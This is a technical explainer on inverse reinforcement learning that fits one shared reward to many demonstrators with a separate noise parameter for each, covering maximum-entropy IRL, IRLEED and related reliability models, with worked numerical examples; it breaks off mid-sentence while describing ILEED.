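# Fitting one reward to many demonstrators by maximum likelihood, with a noise parameter for each

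## Inferring a reward from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical description of what an agent is trying to achieve, from the agent's behaviour. It suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can specify. Most adults can drive across a city, but few could write a formula for how they weigh time against fuel, stress and safety. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) uses city driving to contrast IRL with behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions directly. A robot that has only copied an expert's turns has no demonstration to follow at an intersection the expert never visited, whereas one that has inferred a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can still plan a route.

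Textbook IRL assumes one expert, but real records often come from many demonstrators (people or policies whose behaviour serves as data), some better at the task than others. One family of methods assumes that they all pursue the same unobserved reward, the shared latent reward, with different amounts of noise. The learner picks the reward and a noise parameter for each demonstrator to make all the recorded behaviour most probable. Nearly all the techniques for this come from the single-demonstrator case.

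### States, policies and occupancy

A small robot is on a track with two positions, left and right, and a charging dock on the right. The robot's position is the *state*. At each step the robot takes one of two *actions*, stay or move. A *reward function* assigns a number to each pair of state and action, here 1 if the step ends at the dock and 0 otherwise. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards. The best policy is to move to the dock and stay there, which gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

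*Occupancy* is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair. Starting from the left, the best policy spends its first step on "left, move" and every later step on "right, stay", so the two pairs have occupancies of 0.1 and 0.9. A policy's return is its average reward, weighted by occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same return under every reward function.

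The last quantity is the value of an action, written Q, which is the return from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. From the left, moving is worth 10. Staying earns nothing now and delays the move by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The difference is 1.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. IRL starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it, but that reward is rarely unique. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and identified the size of this set as the key difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Suppose the robot goes to the dock and stays there. A reward of 1 for the dock explains this, and so does a reward of 5. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, because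 it makes every policy optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless; doubling every reward, for example, never changes which policy is best. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the trouble comes from rewards that differ in ways that change the best policy, but only in states the demonstrator never visited. If the track had a third position that the robot never entered, a learner could badly misjudge that position and still fit the record perfectly.

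Mistakes add a further problem. Suppose the robot wanders off the dock once in a hundred steps. A learner that assumes the behaviour is optimal must conclude that leaving the dock is exactly as good as staying on it. To avoid this, the learner needs a model of error.

### Boltzmann choice

The standard model is *Boltzmann choice*: an agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value).

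P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β is the *inverse temperature*. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, its probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that psychologists and economists use the same rule to model human decisions.

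With two options, only the gap between their values matters, and the demonstrator picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)).

| β | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 92% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

So in the model, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, which is plausible for people who are trying to do well. In the table, a gap of 1 at β = 1 gives the same 73% as a gap of 0.5 at β = 2. Choices depend on β and the size of the reward only through their product, so we cannot tell from one demonstrator's behaviour whether they have strong preferences or choose with little noise.

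### From one choice to a sequence

A demonstration is usually a chain of choices, and the value of an action now depends on how the agent will act later. If the agent is noisy now, it will presumably be noisy later too. The *soft Bellman equations* build this in:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V at the next state)

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The value of a state is a "soft maximum" over its actions' values, slightly higher than the largest. The third line defines the policy π as Boltzmann choice again, now using these soft values. Repeated substitution solves the first two lines numerically.

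For the robot at β = 1, both positions have a soft value of 13.1, more than the 10 that a perfect robot earns. This is because the modelled demonstrator, as Gleave and Toyer describe it, maximises return plus a bonus for randomising (the entropy of its choices). The noisy robot's average return is only 7.3, and the bonus adds the other 5.8. At β = 2 the soft value falls to 10.6, and it tends to 10 as β grows. The gap between moving and staying is still exactly 1 in this example, so the 73% and 88% do not change.

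Using ordinary optimal values in the Boltzmann rule can give equally good routes different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. With ordinary values, each branch at the first fork has a probability of 50%, so the lone route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. With soft values, the shared stretch is worth more because two good routes lie beyond it, and each route gets a third. More generally, when actions have deterministic outcomes and there is no discounting, the soft Bellman policy gives every complete path a probability proportional to exp(β × its total reward).

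That path formula no longer holds when outcomes are random. Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation for this case, which multiplies the path formula by the probability of each transition, and Gammelli and colleagues still present it. Gleave and Toyer show that it models a risk-seeking agent. Suppose a shortcut yields 10 or −20 with equal probability, and a safe road yields 0. At β = 1, the approximation gives the shortcut a probability above 99.9%, because exponentiating the reward gives the lucky path a very large weight. The soft Bellman equations average over the outcomes before exponentiating, so they value the shortcut at −5 and give it a probability below 1%.

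### Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood

The *likelihood* of a set of parameter values is the probability that the model, with those values, assigns to the recorded data. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the set of values with the highest likelihood.

Suppose a learner must estimate w, the robot's reward for each step that ends at the dock. The learner fixes β at 1 and observes ten steps, eight of which end there. Each step ends at the dock with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w)), so the likelihood of the record is p⁸(1 − p)². This is 0.0010 at w = 0, 0.0059 at w = 1 and 0.0051 at w = 2. It is highest, at 0.0067, when w = 1.39 and p is 80%.

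The slope of the log-likelihood in this example is 8 − 10p, the number of dock steps observed minus the number the model predicts. At w = 1 the model predicts 7.3, too few, so w should go up. At w = 2 it predicts 8.8, so w should come down. The same holds for richer rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the predicted ones. This is *maximum-entropy IRL*, and the procedure that Gleave and Toyer set out is short:

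1. Guess the weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the policy those weights imply.
3. Run that policy forward to find its occupancy, and from that its predicted feature counts.
4. Move each weight in proportion to observed minus predicted, and repeat until the two agree.

The method's name comes from a second way to derive it. Of the many distributions over behaviour that match the observed counts, the method selects the one with the most entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the counts require. Ziebart and colleagues showed that this gives the same answer as maximum likelihood. In deterministic environments the problem is also convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum. A neural network can replace the weighted sum, but then only the likelihood argument still applies.

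Because the fitted policy matches the demonstrator's feature counts, it earns exactly what the demonstrator earned if the true reward is any weighted sum of those features. The demonstrator's mistakes therefore lower the policy's reward too. Maximising the fitted reward can produce better behaviour. With w = 1.39, a planner that does this goes to the dock every time, although the robot it learned from went there only 80% of the time.

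Maximum likelihood gives a single estimate. The Bayesian alternative starts from a *prior*, the probabilities of the candidate rewards before anyone sees data, then multiplies each probability by that reward's likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*. If w could only be 0, 1 or 2, each equally probable beforehand, the posterior probabilities after the ten steps would be 8%, 49% and 43%. Unlike a single estimate, these show how uncertain w remains after ten steps, but the Bayesian method takes more computation. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments, while methods based on maximum entropy had worked on simulated robots with continuous movement.

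### Comparisons instead of actions

People can also reveal a reward by judging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, an *annotator* sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. When asked to name the president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa. The annotator preferred the second answer.

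The usual model for such data is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the first answer wins with probability

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. This is Boltzmann choice between two options at β = 1, so an answer whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. There is no sequence, hence no need for the soft Bellman equations, and with a reward linear in features the maximum-likelihood fit reduces to ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. As Liu and colleagues stress, the comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding 100 to every answer's reward would leave each probability as it was.

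### Many people, one model

So far we have assumed a single demonstrator with a single β, but real datasets seldom fit that assumption. Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles, and fitted one "collective utility function" to all of them. It predicted withheld trips better than the alternatives, matching 79% of the route distance, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route. This *pooled fit* ignored who drove which trip and gave every driver the same noise level. That may be a tolerable simplification for professional drivers on familiar streets.

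It is harder to defend where skill varies widely. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people steer a robot arm remotely and sorted them into a "better", an "okay" and a "worse" pair. One task was to fit a square nut onto a rod. Plain behaviour cloning on 100 demonstrations from the better pair produced policies that succeeded 59% of the time, against 22% for the worse pair. Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's lowered success from 59% to 47%. But with a network that remembers earlier steps, the same addition raised success from 66% to 73%. Weak demonstrations evidently contain some useful information, but whether they help depends on the learner.

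Using the same recordings, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* that, on the nut task with a 25-second limit, a learner needs 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the worse pair as from the better pair to succeed equally often. The ratio drops to 1.11 with a 100-second limit, so much of the gap comes from the worse pair being slower. A half-and-half mix needs 13% more demonstrations than the separate values of its two halves predict, and a longer limit does not remove this excess. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on the mix succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained on the worse pair alone. These results are for behaviour cloning, so they show that pooling can hurt performance, but they do not measure its effect on IRL.

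Demonstrators differ in more than skill. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head, a grip that may slip when a robot copies it. Liu and colleagues call human feedback on chatbots noisy and subjective, and say it varies between annotators.

Beliaev and Pedarsani argue that standard IRL, applied to such a mixture, yields an averaged policy. For example, suppose a veteran steers the robot on its track for 20 steps and ends 19 of them at the dock, while a novice ends 13 of 20 there. The pooled record has 32 dock steps out of 40, so the fit again returns w = 1.39 and describes a demonstrator who is right 80% of the time, although the veteran is right 95% of the time and the novice 65%. If both want the robot at the dock equally strongly, β should account for the difference between them, and the veteran's β is nearly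 five times the novice's.

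## One shared reward, one noise parameter for each demonstrator

The learner fits one set of reward parameters, θ, shared by all demonstrators, and a separate inverse temperature, β_i, for each demonstrator i, so the veteran and the novice can have different noise levels. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) used an early relative of this method, estimating the reward weights together with a single expertise level β for a whole set of demonstrations. With N demonstrators, the method here estimates N such levels.

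### The joint likelihood

Demonstrator i's policy comes from the soft Bellman equations with β_i in place of β. The log-likelihood of all the records together is

log L(θ, β₁, …, β_N) = Σ over demonstrators i, Σ over i's steps, of log π(a | s; θ, β_i) + constant

The constant collects the probabilities of the starting states and transitions, which do not depend on θ or the β_i. The learner needs a record of which demonstrator produced each step, but nobody has to rank or score the demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that does need scores, because it sets each β_i beforehand from a declared bound on how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal, and then fits only the reward.

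In the track example, the pooled fit gave both people an 80% chance of ending a step at the dock. The joint fit gives the veteran 95% and the novice 65%, which makes the combined record 22 times as probable as under the pooled fit. If w, the reward for a dock step, is held at 1.39, the veteran's β is 2.12 and the novice's is 0.45. Only the products β_i × w affect behaviour, so the learner has to fix the scale, for instance by holding one β at 1.

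That example has only one reward to learn, and both fits get its sign right. With two rewards, pooling can distort their relative values. Suppose that charging a robot and delivering a parcel are worth 1 each, and that each recorded choice is between one of these options and doing nothing, which is worth 0. For either option, the veteran takes it 95% of the time and the novice 65% of the time. But the veteran's record has 90 charging choices and 10 parcel choices, and the novice's has 10 and 90. On average, the pooled record then shows 92 charges out of 100 and 68 deliveries out of 100. A pooled fit at β = 1 values charging at 2.44 and delivering at 0.75, so a robot that planned with those values would pass up three deliveries to charge once. The joint fit can match all four success rates with equal rewards, because it can treat the novice, who made most of the parcel choices, as noisier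 than the veteran.

### The gradients

For a linear reward r = θ · f, where f is the vector of features, the gradients follow from the single-demonstrator case. Multiplying the soft Bellman equations by β_i gives the same equations at an inverse temperature of 1, with r replaced by β_i r. The weights of this rescaled reward are u_i = β_i θ.

Gleave and Toyer derive the slope for a single vector of weights, here u_i. In the rescaled equations, the log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). This equals the immediate reward, plus the discounted expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Now add these terms along a trajectory, weighting step t by γ^t. Each intermediate state's value appears once with a plus sign, as the next state, and once with a minus sign, as the current state, so these values cancel. What remains is

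log-likelihood of a trajectory = u_i · (its discounted feature counts) − V(starting state) + constant

The slope of V with respect to u_i is the vector of feature counts that the modelled policy expects to collect from the starting state. So the slope of the whole expression is observed minus predicted feature counts, as before. Call this difference, summed over all of demonstrator i's trajectories, d_i. The chain rule then gives both gradients:

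slope for θ = Σ β_i d_i

slope for β_i = θ · d_i

Gleave and Toyer qualify the derivation in two ways. When outcomes are random, the values cancel exactly only if the recorded transitions occur in their true proportions, and in a finite record they do so only approximately. When γ is below 1, the weights γ^t make later actions count for less, so the maximised quantity is no longer strictly the probability of the record.

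The β_i in the first gradient acts as a weight. A given change in θ alters a sharp chooser's behaviour more than a noisy chooser's, so a mismatch in the sharp chooser's record has a larger effect on θ. In the second gradient, θ · d_i is the return the demonstrator achieved minus the return the model predicts for them, both measured with the current reward estimate. β_i rises when the demonstrator does better than predicted and falls when they do worse.

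In the track example, the pooled fit has w = 1.39 and both β at 1. The model predicts 16 dock steps out of 20 for each person. The veteran made 19, so d = +3, and the novice made 13, so d = −3. These differences cancel in the slope for w, so a learner that could change only w would stop here. But the slope for β is 1.39 × 3 = +4.2 for the veteran and −4.2 for the novice, so raising the veteran's β and lowering the novice's increases the likelihood.

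The predicted return rises with β_i, so the fit settles where predicted and achieved returns are equal, if such a value exists. None exists for a veteran who ends all 20 steps at the dock, because every increase in β_i makes that record more probable and the estimate grows without bound. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences* avoids this by searching only up to a chosen maximum. If the learner rules out negative values, a demonstrator who earns less than random behaviour would under the current reward estimate gets β_i = 0, and their record then does not affect θ.

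Adding the β_i also makes the optimisation harder. In a deterministic environment, the log-likelihood is concave in θ for fixed β_i, and concave in each β_i for fixed θ. It is not concave in θ and the β_i together, because they are multiplied by each other. A learner that follows the gradients can therefore stop at a local optimum.

### IRLEED

The fullest version of the method is IRLEED, named after the initials of its paper's title, which Beliaev and Pedarsani presented at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It adds a second way for demonstrators to go wrong. A driver who overestimates the delay from left turns will avoid them consistently, and no value of β describes that, because β only controls how random the choices are. IRLEED therefore gives each demonstrator a perceived reward:

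r_i = (θ + ε_i) · f

Here ε_i is a vector of errors, one for each feature. The driver's entry for left turns would be negative. Beliaev and Pedarsani call ε_i the demonstrator's accuracy and β_i their precision. Demonstrator i follows the soft Bellman policy for r_i at inverse temperature β_i. The gradients change very little:

slope for θ = Σ β_i d_i

slope for ε_i = β_i d_i

slope for β_i = (θ + ε_i) · d_i

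The algorithm alternates between working out what each demonstrator would do under the current estimates and correcting the estimates:

1. Choose starting values for θ and for every ε_i and β_i.
2. For each demonstrator, solve the soft Bellman equations for the reward (θ + ε_i) · f at β_i.
3. Run each resulting policy forward to find its expected feature counts, by calculation if the transition probabilities are known and by simulation if not.
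4. Subtract these from the demonstrator's observed counts to get d_i, and move θ, ε_i and β_i along the three slopes.
5. Repeat from step 2 until θ stops changing, then discard the ε_i and β_i and plan with θ.

Each pass solves one planning problem per demonstrator, whereas a pooled fit solves only one. Fixing every ε_i at 0 and every β_i at 1 reduces IRLEED to ordinary maximum-entropy IRL.

Beliaev and Pedarsani define d_i with average feature counts per trajectory. But their likelihood is a product over trajectories, so its exact gradient uses total feature counts, which gives a demonstrator with twice as many trajectories twice the weight. If everyone supplies the same number of trajectories, θ moves in the same direction either way.

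### Keeping the bias terms small

The slope for θ is the sum of the slopes for the ε_i. Once each ε_i is fitted so that its demonstrator's mismatch is zero, the slope for θ is also zero and θ stops changing. Beliaev and Pedarsani point out that the likelihood alone would allow a shared reward of zero, with a separate reward in each ε_i. That would fit every record well, but the learner would find out nothing about what the demonstrators have in common.

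Their remedy is an ℓ2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared size of the deviations and reflects an assumption that each demonstrator's reward differs only slightly from the common one. In the linear model, suppose the penalty is (λ/2)‖ε_i‖² for each demonstrator. At an optimum, setting the slope for ε_i to zero gives β_i d_i = λε_i, and setting the slope for θ to zero makes the β_i d_i sum to zero. So the ε_i also sum to zero, and θ is the plain average of the demonstrators' perceived rewards. If one driver overestimates the delay from left turns and another underestimates it equally, the errors cancel. If every driver overestimates it, the common part of the error goes into θ.

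A noisy demonstrator counts equally in that average, but β_i still affects the perceived reward. Since ε_i = β_i d_i / λ, a low β_i keeps ε_i small, and the perceived reward close to the shared one, unless the mismatch is large.

The penalty also needs a fixed scale to work. Halving θ and every ε_i while doubling every β_i leaves all behaviour unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. An optimiser could repeat this until the penalty was negligible, without removing any bias. Holding the average β_i constant would prevent this.

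The order of the updates also matters. In their gridworld experiments, where agents move around a small grid, Beliaev and Pedarsani let θ converge before updating ε and β, and ran this cycle twice. With ε_i = 0 and β_i = 1 at the start, the first stage is exactly the pooled fit, so the shared reward explains as much of the demonstrations as it can before the individual terms are fitted to what remains.

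### The neural version

Solving a planning problem for every demonstrator at every pass is feasible on a small grid but takes a lot of computation in a video game. For larger problems, IRLEED builds on inverse soft-Q learning, which *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) developed for a single expert.

Ordinary IRL proposes a reward and then solves for Q. Garg and colleagues start from Q and read the reward off it. At β = 1, the soft Bellman equations rearrange to

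r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected V at the next state), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

On the robot's track, with a reward of 1 for dock steps, Q is 12.82 for an action that ends at the dock and 11.82 for one that does not. The discounted value of the next state is 0.9 × 13.13 = 11.82 in both cases. Subtracting this from Q gives the rewards, 1 and 0. The Boltzmann rule turns the same Q into a policy, so a single neural network can represent both reward and policy, and there is no inner planning problem to solve.

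Garg and colleagues train this network to maximise

(average of φ(r) over the expert's state-action pairs) − (1 − γ) × (average V at the starting states)

where r is the reward read off from Q, and φ is a concave function that discourages extreme rewards. If φ(r) is simply r, this is the trajectory log-likelihood from the gradient derivation, multiplied by 1 − γ. The objective is concave in Q, though not in the weights of a neural network that represents Q. The learner can also estimate it from recordings alone, without trying anything out in the environment.

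Beliaev and Pedarsani add a trainable β_i and a small extra network ε_i for each demonstrator. For tasks with a finite list of actions, demonstrator i chooses with probability proportional to exp(β_i (Q + 0.01 ε_i)). The factor of 0.01, an ℓ2 penalty and a learning rate one tenth of the main network's keep the individual terms small at first. On Atari games, they also did not train ε_i and β_i for the first 300,000 of one million steps.

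This implementation adds the bias to Q instead of to the reward, which changes what the bias means. If a driver wrongly thinks a distant bridge is slow, a biased reward at the bridge affects every earlier turn through planning, so one error explains many detours. A bias in Q needs a separate value for each of those turns and doesn't explain why the driver made them. The network is easier to train, but its ε_i is closer to a habit than to a mistaken belief about the task.

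### What a pooled fit earns

Beliaev and Pedarsani motivate the extra parameters with a proposition about pooled fits. If every demonstrator supplies the same number of trajectories, the policy from a pooled fit earns exactly the demonstrators' average return under the true reward. The proposition applies the feature-matching result for a single demonstrator to the average feature counts. On the track, with a true reward of 1 per dock step, the veteran earns 9.5 on average and the novice 6.5. The pooled policy is at the dock 80% of the time and earns 8.0. The pooled policy would earn more if the veteran had supplied more of the data.

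The proposition also states that this average is no higher than the return of the policy for the true reward. This holds if that policy maximises return, in which case it earns 10 on the track. It can fail if that policy is the soft Bellman policy at β = 1, which earns 7.3 with the same true reward. The pooled policy earns more, 8.0, because the veteran is more precise than the soft Bellman policy at β = 1.

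The result also applies to the fitted policy and not to the fitted reward, since planning with the pooled reward on the track still beats both demonstrators. Pooling does lasting damage when it distorts the reward itself, as it did with charging and parcels.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) has a similar average-return result for teachers who make no random errors. Each teacher acts optimally for a personal reward, which is a shared reward plus random noise, much like IRLEED's θ + ε_i. Given enough teachers and long enough trajectories, any policy that matches their feature counts earns approximately their average return, which can be quite good if the noise is small.

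But they also proved that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the average, even with unlimited data. Their example has three actions. One is best under the shared reward, but the noise makes each action optimal for exactly a third of the teachers. A second shared reward, with a different best action, produces the same split, so the data can't determine which action is best. IRLEED's extra parameters therefore make it possible to beat the average but don't guarantee it. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises their likelihood, but other values maximise it too.

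### A weight for consistency

The following example, calculated for this report and not taken from published work, illustrates how far the β_i can protect the shared reward from poor demonstrators. There are two actions, one better than the other. One demonstrator picks the better action 90 times in 100, and m others each pick it 30 times in 100. There are no bias terms, and every β_i must be at least 0.

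A pooled fit gives the top rank to whichever action is more common in the combined record. The better action's share of that record is (90 + 30m) / (100 + 100m), which is above one half only if m is below 2.

In the joint fit, the shared reward can rank either action first. If it ranks the better action first, some β reproduces the good demonstrator's 90% rate of choosing that action. The others chose it less than half the time, so their best-fitting β is 0, which predicts 50%. If the reward ranks the worse action first, some β reproduces the others' 70% rate of choosing that action, and the good demonstrator's best-fitting β is 0.

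We can compare the two rankings by how much log-likelihood each record gains from being fitted instead of treated as coin flips. A coin flip has a log-probability of −ln 2, or −0.693 nats (units of natural logarithm). For someone who picks one action with probability p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and a well-fitted record has an average log-probability of minus this entropy. The gain per choice is therefore ln 2 minus the entropy, which is 0.368 nats for the good demonstrator and 0.082 for each of the others, a ratio of about 4.5. So the right ranking has the higher likelihood up to m = 4 and the lower likelihood at m = 5.

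| Others (m) | Better action's share of pooled record | Pooled ranking | Log-likelihood advantage of right ranking in joint fit | Joint ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | right | +28.6 | right |
| 2 | 50% | tie | +20.3 | right |
| 3 | 45% | wrong | +12.1 | right |
| 4 | 42% | wrong | +3.9 | right |
| 5 | 40% | wrong | −4.3 | wrong |

The joint column assumes that the learner finds the global optimum. A learner that first fits θ with every β at 1, then adjusts the β_i, may miss it. At m = 3, the first stage ranks the worse action first. Under that ranking, lowering the good demonstrator's β always raises the likelihood, so the learner lowers it to 0, and it raises the others' β to fit their 70%. It stops at a local optimum with the wrong ranking, although the right ranking would make the data e^12 times as probable. Starting from several different rewards would avoid this.

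Bias terms help only a little here. With every β fixed at 1 and a very weak penalty on ε_i, the shared reward difference is the average of the individual differences. The individual differences are ln 9 = 2.20 for the good demonstrator and ln(3/7) = −0.85 for each of the others. The ranking is therefore right at m = 2 and wrong at m = 3.

The weight, ln 2 minus the entropy, is the same for someone who picks the better action 90% of the time and someone who picks it 10% of the time, so it measures consistency, which is only a proxy for correctness. The proxy works well when the other demonstrators are close to guessing. If they picked the better action 45 times in 100, the pooled fit would tie at m = 8, but the joint fit would rank the actions correctly up to m = 73. When the others are reliably wrong, the proxy works badly. A single demonstrator who always picks the worse action has the highest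 possible weight, 0.693, and outweighs an equally long record from anyone who usually picks the better action but sometimes doesn't.

The Boltzmann model with β_i ≥ 0 rules out people who pick the worse of two actions more than half the time. In a two-action problem with no such people, a pooled fit with enough data also ranks the actions correctly. The danger is that real demonstrators may favor the worse action because they share a misconception or a bad habit.

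Reliable outside information about skill helps, up to a point. Suppose we fix β at 5 for the 90% demonstrator and at 1 for each of the m demonstrators who are always wrong. The slope at equal rewards is then proportional to 5 × 0.4 − 0.5m, so the fitted ranking is correct up to m = 3, whereas with free β_i it is already wrong at m = 1. Kim and colleagues prove that no fixed set of positive weights is enough in general. Their example has one demonstrator who is nearly always right and m who are always wrong. For a large enough m, every maximum-likelihood reward favours the wrong action by a wide margin. They attribute this to the fact that likelihood fitting tends to assign high reward to whatever is frequent in the data.

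Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, face the same ambiguity in a model that does allow for systematic mistakes. They object to an earlier method that treats poor behaviour as uniformly random choice. In their model, every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, one good and one bad, in unknown proportions. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad", along with the proportions, doesn't change the predicted data. Pan and colleagues therefore have to ask an expert about at least one recorded action to determine which policy is the good one.

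## Other ways to model a demonstrator's reliability

IRLEED fits one β_i per demonstrator, using that demonstrator's record. Other methods set β in advance, predict it from personal characteristics, let it vary from task to task, or let it be negative. Some replace β with a different parameter, such as the probability that an annotator reports the wrong answer. Each parameter describes a different kind of mistake, so the choice affects what the learner infers from an error.

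### Origins in economics and crowd labelling

Most of these parameters are older than reward learning. Economists who study consumer choice model a product's utility as a weighted sum of its attributes plus a random error. They can infer from choices only how large the weights are relative to the error, so they usually set the size of the error, called its *scale*, to the same value for everyone. From 1999, Louviere and colleagues argued that much of the variation among consumers is variation in this scale, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others. Feit's *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* dates the first models with a continuously varying scale to 2007.

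The other source is work on combining the judgements of fallible people. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated observers' error rates in patient records without knowing the patients' true responses. Crowd-work websites later made the same problem common, and in 2013 Chen and colleagues published Crowd-BT, which adds a reliability parameter for each worker to the Bradley–Terry model.

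*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) applies the economists' model to people who compare chatbot answers. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) adapts a model of image labellers to demonstrations.

Papers variously call much the same number scale, accuracy, competency, rationality or trust. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, use β for a true temperature, so their experts have a low β. But *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses "temperature" for a number that is 0 when an annotator labels at random. Below, β is always the inverse temperature.

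### Setting β or estimating it

Some methods fix each β_i before they fit the reward, as Kim and colleagues do. For comparisons, the model is then

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_i (r₁ − r₂)))

with β_i known. If the reward is linear in features, this is still ordinary logistic regression, after multiplying each annotator's feature differences by β_i. The hard part is getting the number. Suppose a supervisor declares that an annotator picks the better answer 90% of the time. If the answers typically differ in reward by 1, this implies β = 2.2, but if they differ by 3, it implies β = 0.73. So a declared accuracy determines β only if we also know how hard the choices were. Many crowd-work platforms test their workers on questions with known answers instead, but Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, point out that such questions are often unavailable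 and cost money to ask.

Estimating β along with the reward avoids both problems. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues describe two procedures for doing this, one person at a time. The first computes posterior probabilities on a fixed grid of candidate rewards and expertise levels, which is quick but works poorly if nothing on the grid resembles the person. The second searches over continuous values. Their definition of expertise is relative to the person's own objective, so someone who skilfully pursues an odd goal counts as an expert. That person would look noisy in a model that fits one shared reward to many demonstrators.

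A freely estimated β needs a reasonable amount of data from each person, and it gives no prediction for someone new. One remedy is to treat β as a function of what we know about people. In the scale-heterogeneity model of Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, person n values an option with attributes x at

U = σ_n (w · x) + random error, where σ_n = exp(c + θ · z_n + τ ε_n)

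Everyone shares the weights w. The multiplier σ_n plays the role of β. It depends on personal characteristics z_n, such as age, and on a standard normal draw ε_n, which accounts for differences the characteristics don't capture. The constant c keeps the average σ_n at 1. Without the characteristics, τ alone determines how much σ_n varies between people. At τ = 1, someone at the 10th percentile has σ_n = 0.17 and someone at the 90th has 2.2. When two options differ in value by 2, the first person picks the better one 58% of the time and the second 99% of the time.

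Fiebig and colleagues compared models on ten sets of survey choices about products and services such as medical tests, mobile phones and pizza delivery. On all ten, models with varying scale beat the usual alternative, in which only tastes vary, according to two criteria that penalise extra parameters. The best model let only scale vary on three sets but let both scale and tastes vary on the other seven, where a shared reward with individual noise levels was therefore not enough. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (2010) reports that ignoring differences in taste distorted estimates such as willingness to pay, and that ignoring differences in scale may matter much less.

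The exponential keeps σ_n positive, so everyone must agree on which attributes are good. This is reasonable for price or quality but not for brands. Some respondents chose the same option almost every time, whatever its attributes. When Fiebig and colleagues let the scale multiply the brand terms as well, this loyalty pushed τ towards enormous values, so they left those terms unscaled. A reward learner with no term for habits could likewise attribute a habit to very precise judgement.

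Liu, Lu and Sun replace the exponential with a linear function:

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x)

Here x describes the annotator or the context, ψ₀ and ψ are functions that the researcher picks, and the learner estimates γ. ψ₀ has no free coefficient, which fixes the scale. This form suits datasets like PRISM, where 1,500 participants from 75 countries gave feedback, because the learner can pool feedback from people with similar backgrounds to estimate β. But it has no random term, so if x contains only background characteristics, a careful and a careless annotator with the same background get the same β.

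### Expertise that varies with the task

An annotator may be excellent on medical questions and poor on legal ones. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that a single β per person cannot represent this.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues address it for demonstrations with ILEED, the predecessor of IRLEED. ILEED learns a policy directly, without a reward. It describes each state s by a vector f(s), which says how much each of several skills matters there, and each demonstrator i by a vector ω_i of skill levels. Expertise at a state is

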